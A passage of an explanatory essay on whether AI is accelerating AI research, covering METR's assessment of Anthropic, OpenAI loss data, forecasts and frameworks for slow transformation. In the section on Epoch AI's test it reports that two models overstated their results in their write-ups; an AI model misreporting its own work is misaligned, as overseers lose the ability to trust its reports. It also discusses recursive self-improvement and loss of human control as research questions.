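| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The limits on software are the most speculative input. Forethought guesses that the first fully automated researcher will need about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning, give or take a factor of 100. It then estimates how far a learning system could improve on the human brain, since people see little data for the number of connections in their brains, spend much of their time on irrelevant subjects, and share what they know slowly through language. Forethought multiplies its guesses about such factors and lowers the highest total because some of them may overlap.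 It estimates that training could become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient. The biggest documented gain it could find was about 100-fold, for GPT-2 over three years.

In 57% of the simulations, AI makes at least three years of progress, at the 2020 to 2024 pace, within one year. Three years of progress is about the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. In 18%, AI makes at least ten years of progress within one year. It makes at least three years of progress within four months in 41% of the simulations, and at least ten in 12%. Requiring the company to retrain its models hardly changes the results. Letting automation arrive gradually raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, though that version also uses more optimistic inputs.

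Forethought concludes that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast, and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a completely new approach to AI. It places this view between those of people who dismiss an explosion and people who expect an almost unlimited one, and says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

In the typical case, the feedback loop adds little speed and mostly keeps the pace from dropping too soon. At the median values, r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily towards zero as software approaches its limits, dropping below 1 only a sixth of the way there. By then the loop has made progress roughly 30% faster, on top of the immediate eightfold speed-up. That initial speed-up alone would give about four years of overall progress in a year, since software accounted for about half of recent progress.

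The main result therefore depends heavily on the size of the first jump, for which there is little evidence. Five researchers' answers implied a software speed-up of about 10-fold when they were asked directly and 28-fold when they were asked about each source of speed-up separately. A simple economic formula gives 15-fold, but it assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce chips fairly well. If labour were a poorer substitute (ρ = −0.5), the jump could be no more than fourfold, which would mean about two years of progress in the first year.

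Others expect less. Forethought cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would continue past one tenfold gain, or about a year of progress. Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion, and he stressed the "probably".

### When is a speed-up no longer an explosion?

Governments need to know how much progress AI will make in the time it takes them to respond, and the shape of the curve is a poor guide to that. Ord points out that if self-improvement made everything ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year. That would be dangerous even if the pace never rose again.

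Suppose a government needs two years to write a law and put it into force. At today's pace, the drafters have to anticipate two years of AI progress. If progress is twice as fast, they have to anticipate what would now take four years, which is hard but not hopeless. If it is ten times as fast, they have to anticipate what would now take twenty years, and the law will probably be obsolete before it takes effect.

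Waiting for proof that an explosion has begun would be risky. In Li and colleagues' basic model, which has no delay, an ideal observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows in advance how sharply an explosion would accelerate. If each improvement doubled the quality of the software, that observer would need nine of them to tell an explosion from steady growth with 95% reliability. This would take about 17 months on average, usually leaving only one to three months before the model reached infinity. Smaller, more frequent improvements would give an earlier warning, but real observers would know much less than the ideal one.

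For planning purposes, a reasonable threshold is about three years of progress, at today's pace, in one year. Above it, governments would need laws and safety measures ready in advance, even if progress soon levelled off. They could treat a lasting twofold speed-up, which is below the threshold, as a faster version of the progress they already face. The right threshold also depends on how quickly institutions can act. If a regulator could revise its rules in a month, then even at ten times today's pace it would face only ten months' worth of progress between revisions, less than the two years' worth that a two-year legislative process faces now.

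## What does AI research show so far?

Almost everyone in this debate expects AI to speed up AI research to some degree, so evidence of a speed-up can't settle it alone. They disagree about whether the pace will keep rising. If an explosion is coming, it should keep rising as AI takes over more of the work, even if companies hire people and buy chips no faster than before. A laboratory that made two years' worth of progress in 2026 might make four years' worth in 2027. If bottlenecks or diminishing returns are stronger, AI should still write far more code and run far more experiments, but the pace of progress should rise modestly and then settle, or rise only as long as spending does.

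The most useful evidence would therefore show how fast models are improving, how much of any change in that rate is due to AI, and whether the rate is still rising. Companies more often publish figures that are easier to collect, such as how productive their researchers feel or how often an agent finishes a task.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

A small team from METR, which took no payment, studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about 15 staff interviews and on internal data about training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't test the unreleased models itself.

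METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how difficult the test tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. After considering other evidence as well, most of the team settled on "about twice" as fast, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

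The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The rise could also be partly a single jump. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and was probably much larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and no other change. Later unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos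 and a steeper slope after it. A slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well.

| Way of analysing the scores | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 |

All of these figures are above 1, but the lowest would barely count as a speed-up. Even the main estimate is below the planning threshold of three years of progress in one year.

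Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The hidden evidence may be stronger than the public evidence, but outsiders can't check it and have to trust METR. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

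Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x, and that METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

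### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. If the pace went from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less sure about the 80% figure, and it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

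AI progress has sped up before because people invented a new method. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four capability measures it examined, and reasoning models seemed to be responsible. Their scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. So a method invented by people can, without any feedback loop, speed up progress by as much as METR measured.

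Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own work and found no significant one, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Someone who believes in bottlenecks would predict this combination of a great deal of AI-written code and little change in pace.

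But a few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google's recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in November 2026. Things may have changed quickly, or he may have used the term loosely enough to include engineers with coding assistants. The October finding deserves more weight because it came with measurements. That finding also makes generalising from Anthropic risky, since Google's researchers had strong coding models too.

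### How twelvefold becomes twofold

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason. In an earlier METR trial, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial with newer tools, which failed mainly because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial underestimates the benefit. Surveys avoid that problem, but METR (2026) concluded in May that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because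 people answer such questions unreliably.

Still, a very large gain for each researcher is compatible with a mere doubling of the company's pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. A model's capabilities depend on its software and on the compute used to train it. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
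2. Better software takes both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so by 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The boost to labour therefore has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, and Cotra puts it at perhaps tenfold by now.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. The second step corresponds to a ρ of 0, at which labour and compute replace each other fairly well. At a ρ of −0.4, a 2.5-fold software speed-up would take about 11 times the labour, and a threefold speed-up about 22 times. At a ρ of −1, neither is possible because the formula caps the speed-up at twofold. So if METR's estimate and Cotra's first step are roughly right, and compute for experiments grew no faster than before, the tightest compute bottleneck that economists have proposed does not apply to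 Anthropic, though looser ones still might.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers said Mythos made them four times as productive, but outside estimates were much lower. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the true figure was about 1.6. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, just enough to notice. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that estimates like Greenblatt's were probably too low for Anthropic. The company's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, which on standard economic assumptions implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual productivity.

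If METR's doubling is right, those who discounted the staff reports did so too heavily. That counts in favour of those who expect an explosion, because they were closer to the result before anyone had measured it.

### What agents can do alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents inside the company complete research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

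AI agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

These rates don't directly measure how much agents speed up research. If all research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents did 46% of them instantly while people did the rest at the old pace, research would go only 1.85 times as fast. The sample also changes over time, because researchers decide which tasks to give agents. The figures understate the gain if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid the tasks agents fail.

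A lasting explosion would also require AI to come up with new research ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weak evidence that AI can invent such methods.

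Kirgis and colleagues found a similar divide in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering but fell short on the research, and the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and the models have since improved. METR found a similar limit at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

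Most automatic tests miss this weakness because they check only whether an answer passes. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark. The tests are also getting too easy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR says the same of Anthropic's benchmarks, on which models increasingly score close to the maximum.

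### Seven times faster than almost nothing

Companies first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining. Further training, much of it reinforcement learning, then teaches the model to reason, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Its major advantage over benchmarks is that no model gets close to a perfect score.

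In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold figure is so large partly because it compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI was making most of its progress outside pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly, but nearly all the improvement came after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored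 127 and 149 on a capabilities index.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, offers an explanation in which AI systems did none of the research. It recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once, and it says that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for the two years before. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied two years of human ideas together and then used chips it had not been able to exploit. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that other explanations should have to improve on it. That seems right, since the loss data don't show whether people or AI did the research.

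Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits its sample of code was small. Data from a second company, Anthropic, should help. Kaplan (2026) published its loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

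### The rising price of progress

Sceptics can accept most of these measurements and still ask what the progress cost. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), by the writer and technologist Ramez Naam, argues that no explosion is imminent. In November, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas stressed in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* that each unit of progress costs more than the one before.

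Naam had also questioned whether Mythos marked a break in the trend. On Anthropic's index, it looked like six months of progress in two months. According to a comment under Todd's article, Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public index to compare them with those of OpenAI's and Google's models. On that scale, Mythos was roughly on the existing trend. Naam did this before METR saw the later, unreleased models, but his result fits METR's finding that the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 once other developers are included.

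Rising costs rule out an explosion only if they rise too fast for the growing supply of AI labour to keep up.

The objection is stronger against the claim that the speed-up of 2026 came from better software alone. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that Anthropic uses for training, but running agents is a separate use of chips, and at OpenAI it had grown enormously. If a laboratory doubles its pace by giving every researcher much more computing power, part of the speed-up comes from that extra power, and the laboratory could not repeat it with a fixed stock of chips.

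Progress per dollar or per chip would distinguish the two cases much better than progress per year, but none of the companies' headline figures measures either.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he says models can now solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, even though they can't edit his videos. He thinks models improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check their success, and that AI research can be checked this way "just like math". Researchers can score a new method by its pretraining loss, or by how fast the resulting model learns an unfamiliar video game.

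Patel then argues that AI systems that were superb at AI research but mediocre at other things could still produce successors that were good at everything. Researchers built the Transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to work for images and much else. He imagines these research systems fitting the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year.

One critic he quotes, Cindy Wu, replies that the hard part is defining a measure that models can't game. Patel says there are many measures to choose from. But Wu has a point, because the most natural measure, loss, would have missed the whole advance from GPT-4o to o3. A company that automated the search for lower loss might have overlooked reasoning models.

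The comparison with mathematics also fails because results in AI research take more compute to check. A computer can check a formal proof with very little compute, so a model can fail thousands of times before it succeeds. Testing a new training method requires training a model, so trial and error uses up the chips that may be the bottleneck. A good benchmark score may also just mean that the model learned the benchmark, whereas a formally correct proof stays correct.

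Epoch AI's test comes closest to testing the analogy directly. Models had a clear way to score their methods and plenty of money for experiments, but still got only 15% and 2% of the way. However, models failed at famous open problems in mathematics for years and then solved a series of them within months, so failures by models that have already been replaced are weak evidence that newer ones will fail too. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027.

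The gains in mathematics are evidence that AI can become very good at a kind of research very suddenly. Even if the analogy were perfect, they would not be evidence that each discovery makes the next one come sooner, because proving a theorem does not usually make a model more capable. Discoveries in AI research might speed up later ones, but that depends on r and on the bottlenecks.

Patel has a better answer to the worry about training data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers do that work without expert knowledge of other fields, so automated researchers could probably do it too. The comparison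 does not show how much additional filtering could improve the data.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They mostly agreed that agents would go from assisting to developing AI on their own, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics doubted explosive growth more than company researchers did. Company researchers see unreleased models that academics don't, but they also work among people who have staked their careers on AI's success, so it's hard to say whose views deserve more weight. The interviews also predate the period in which METR measured a speed-up.

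Forecasts have changed a lot since then. In February 2026, Kwa described a simple model in METR's *Notes* in which AI does 99% of AI research by about 2032. By November, all the contributors to the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down a great deal. Before that, even the contributor with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The contributors now see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reads the update as predicting that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027.

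The update relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one laboratory, Anthropic, so it isn't independent support for what METR found. If the true speed-up there was a factor of 1.3 instead of 2, much of the reason for changing the forecast would disappear. Cotra and Mowshowitz both say that naively extrapolating METR's result leads to superintelligence or fully automated research within about a year. That extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, which is the point in dispute.

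### A speed-up, but not yet a loop

By late 2026, AI was almost certainly speeding up AI research in at least one leading laboratory. Every way of analysing Anthropic's scores gives some acceleration, the company's private figures agree with METR's, and training compute does not explain the acceleration. The size of the effect is much less certain, and Google's experience suggests it may vary a good deal between companies.

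Nobody has shown that the speed-up is causing further speed-up. METR's figure compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate since. A pace that doubled and then stayed there could produce the same figure as one that was still climbing, and one year of scores is not enough to tell which happened. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the details, and a bottleneck may not appear until research speeds up enough to hit it.

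A rough calculation suggests that the loop was still below the threshold. dprkay gives the recent rise in Anthropic's index as 29 points a year. If Cotra's tenfold boost to research labour built up over one such year, each point made researchers about 8% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimated about 9%, and calculated that self-sustaining acceleration would require at least 15%. The two indices have different scales and the two calculations may define productivity differently, so the agreement could be luck. The true figure is lower than 8% if some of the boost came before October 2025, and higher if the boost is larger than Cotra thinks.

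Below the threshold, AI's help can still grow every year. By Cotra's third step, Anthropic would need more and more of that help just to stay at twice its old pace as ideas got harder to find. Another year at double speed would therefore suggest that the feedback is too weak to cause an explosion. A pace of three or four times the old one by October 2027, without faster growth in staff or compute, would be much harder for sceptics to explain. The measurements so far fit either outcome. Tadepalli's simulations were also split, with 49% ending in an explosion.

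## What would a non-explosive transformation look like, and how has it been described?

Even if using AI to improve AI never leads to runaway progress, AI could still change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Writers have no agreed name for that outcome, so "non-explosive transformation" serves here as a description.

People who expect a non-explosive transformation do not fit neatly into either side of the usual argument about AI. Fisher and Severini divide the sides into "transformationalists", who think advanced AI will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can live up to such expectations. Someone who expects an enormous change over fifty years agrees with the transformationalists about its size and with many skeptics about its speed. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that the best sceptical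 arguments are likewise about how fast and how far AI will go rather than its direction.

Four descriptions come close to a non-explosive transformation, although their authors were mostly trying to do something else.

### Three grades of transformative AI

Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone wrote *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* because people were using "transformative" for everything from better banking software to a second industrial revolution. They use three criteria to distinguish three grades of transformation. A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, however determined, knowledgeable and well resourced. It is broad if it affects most of the important parts of life. It is extreme if it radically shifts measures of human progress such as income and health, or reverses trends that had seemed permanent.

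| Grade | Irreversible | Broad | Extreme | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Yes | Not required | Not required | Nuclear weapons, in warfare |
| Transformative | Yes | Yes | Not required | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Nuclear weapons permanently changed how great powers weigh going to war with each other, but most of daily life stayed the same. Electricity became part of almost everything, and a country that gave it up would probably kill a great many people, because hospitals and trade depend on it. Yet electricity alone did not change the long-run trends in income and health the way the industrial revolution did.

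No single technology matches the top grade. Historians disagree about how much the steam engine, the obvious candidate, achieved by itself, and the great transitions seem to have come from clusters of inventions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI might reach that grade because it is a method that produces a cluster of technologies, including language systems, machine vision and robots that learn.

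The grades' names are misleading because only the top grade matches Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. A reader who goes by the middle grade's name will wrongly think that AI with an impact like electricity's would meet that definition.

As with Karnofsky's definition, AI could reach the top grade without being as general as a person, for example if many separate systems did most jobs between them. The grades don't specify when AI would reach them or who would be in charge. The paper says, for example, that whether AI surveillance permanently strengthens authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on technology.

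The main weakness of these grades is that each covers any AI with the "potential" to cause the change, so a system could qualify before it had changed anything. That suits forecasters, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a transformation has begun.

### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a transformation through "comprehensive AI services", whereas most early writing about superintelligence imagined one agent with goals of its own. A service is a task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part, that a system performs for a person or another piece of software. In Drexler's account, companies automate more tasks until services cover nearly everything people want done, and nobody needs to build a single general agent.

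Like other work, AI development can be added to the collection as a set of services. It consists of distinct jobs, such as writing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and planning chips, and none of them requires an ability to do everything.

Suppose a hospital wants a system that schedules its operating theatres. One AI service interprets the request and collects the staff's priorities. Others propose designs, train candidate systems, try to make them fail and run further tests on the ones that pass. After release, more services monitor the scheduler, collect complaints and build the next version. The scheduler never learns how to build AI. But improving the training service improves every later product and the next training service, so the network improves recursively even though no program in it rewrites itself.

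Drexler also considers the network general, because he treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A network that can build a service for any new task has that ability, even if each of its parts does only one thing. People stay in charge by deciding what to ask for and overseeing what they get.

Drexler's model describes the form that advanced AI might take. People sometimes read it as a gentle alternative to an intelligence explosion, but while its account of agents is gentler, the change it describes is not necessarily slower. Drexler argues in his first chapter that automating research is the most direct path to an explosion, and says the resulting pace "has no obvious limits". Whether the network explodes still depends on r and on the bottlenecks.

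Drexler's forecast has been partly right so far. He expected that developers would, or easily could, build largely separate systems for translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy. Companies instead found it better to train one very broad model and use it for almost everything. He was closer to right in expecting that building AI would be separate from using it. A released model mostly stays fixed, and the company that makes it automates its own research job by job, with much more success at some jobs than others.

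### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Before 2018, people argued about slow and fast takeoffs, but the criteria for telling them apart were generally ambiguous, according to the research group AI Impacts. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a measurable criterion in his post "Takeoff Speeds". He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

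The world economy currently grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year. So a "slow" takeoff, which Bostrom would have called moderate, would include four years of growth at around six times the present rate.

The test is whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Suppose output grows by 8%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years, and then by 100%. It has more than doubled by the end of the fourth year, so the takeoff was slow. If it instead grows by 3%, 3%, 4% and 10% before the year of 100% growth, it is only 21% larger when that year begins, and the takeoff was fast. Both economies end up growing at the same rate, but people in the first had several years of obvious warning.

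Christiano chose this test because he thought the real disagreement was about what comes before the most powerful systems. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expects weaker AI to have "radically transformed the world" by the time powerful AGI arrives. He argues that if somebody can build AI that makes the economy grow by 100% a year, somebody could probably have built AI good enough for 50% a few years earlier. Yudkowsky, who argued the other side, replied that intermediate stages may always exist and still be too short to matter. His example was the Chicago pile, the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical only an hour before it became critical. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their debate, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

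A slow takeoff in this sense overlaps only partly with a non-explosive transformation. An intelligence explosion could follow straight after the four-year doubling, making the transformation the first stage of the explosion. A transformation could also be too slow to include a four-year doubling. If AI raised world growth to 5% a year for fifty years, output would rise more than elevenfold, but each doubling would take 14 years. That future would contradict both Christiano's prediction and Yudkowsky's.

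The test also leaves out how general the AI is and who controls it, because it measures only output. It may register changes late, too. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that technologies like electricity often raise productivity only after people have made many other inventions to go with them.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known account of a slower transformation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its effects will depend on people and institutions, as the effects of earlier technologies did. The word is misleading, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades.

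Their reasons depend on separating stages that people tend to run together. Invention is the development of new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its wider spread, together with the changes in organisations, laws and habits that make it worth having. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limits:

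- **From model to product.** A model can score well on a test and still be too unreliable for anyone to build a business on. Where mistakes could kill people, developers and regulators also have to check safety, which takes longer.
- **From product to user.** People take time to learn what a tool can do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 companion piece, reports that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically.
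- **From user to organisation.** The largest gains require changes that no individual can make alone. Narayanan's slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology* use the example of electric power in factories, which took decades to pay off because owners had to reorganise production around it. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everybody can see what the delay costs.

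The argument about organisations is the strongest because better AI does least to remove that obstacle. A smarter model can be more reliable and easier to use, but it can't pass a law or make two departments agree. The argument about products is weaker than it was in 2025 because models have become more reliable.

*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, says their argument about invention implies that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because AI can learn many messy real-world tasks only from experience. If that were right, slow diffusion would hold back the loop as well as the economy. This seems plausible for medicine or management, but much less so for AI research, because a laboratory can deploy a new model to its own researchers the day it finishes training. *Lab vs. Life* also suggests that an AI with superhuman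 coding ability might pick up general skills and need less feedback on other tasks.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, control stays mainly with people and organisations, and supervising AI becomes a growing share of most jobs. The AI they describe is far more advanced than in 2025, but they reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent.

A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. This seems right, because how fast a technology spreads is a poor guide to its eventual effects. Tractors and electric motors replaced muscle and left people to do the thinking. A technology that replaces thinking as well could arrive just as gradually and leave people in a very different position.

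### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

In 2025 they treated recursive self-improvement as a side issue. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quoted Narayanan that year as saying that its arrival would follow the usual patterns of diffusion. Their guide said that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and that it would not produce superintelligence anyway, because a system can't remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design.

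The position is now more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He took the possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, and he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In a note that September, he singled out "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop with no people in it, as the point at which human control over AI could break down.

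By November, Kapoor and Narayanan were helping to start a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, while the pace of human and organisational change limits what society gets from them.

They still hold their view of bottlenecks but are less confident that the loop doesn't matter. This makes their position more defensible but also less opposed to the explosion thesis, since someone who thinks an explosion is as likely as not could accept all of the revised version.

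Their comparisons have also shifted. The second sentence of the 2025 essay mentions electricity and the internet, which would put AI in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle grade. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan compared AI in scale to the industrial revolution and said the essay had done so too. Only the industrial revolution comparison would make "normal technology" a description of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

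| | What does the transforming | How general the AI is | How fast change comes | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three grades | One AI technology or a cluster | Need not match a person | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| AI services | A growing network of services | General as a network, while each part can be narrow | Possibly explosive | The people who commission and oversee services |
| Slow takeoff | AI weaker than the most powerful systems to come | Unspecified | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Unspecified |
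| Normal technology | Products, and the organisations that adapt to them | Advanced, but short of superintelligence | Decades | People and organisations |

### Five features to look for

None of these accounts tells an observer how to recognise a non-explosive transformation from the inside. Five features would do most of the work:

| Feature | In a non-explosive transformation | In an intelligence explosion |
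|---|---|---|
| Breadth of ability | Useful in most industries, with gaps | Perhaps broad, perhaps superb only at AI research |
| Autonomy | AI completes long tasks, while people choose them and connect them | AI runs the whole research process |
| Trend in the rate of AI progress | Steady, or a rise that levels off | Keeps rising, to at least three years of progress in one |
| Spread through the economy | Deep enough that firms reorganise around AI | Possibly shallow at first |
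| Concentration of control | Could be high or low | Probably high, because a leading laboratory uses its newest systems first |

The most important factors are how the rate of progress is changing and how deeply AI has spread through the economy. A rate that keeps rising points to an explosion, and until AI has spread deeply, there is no transformation. Breadth, autonomy and control mostly show what kind of transformation it is and how it might end.

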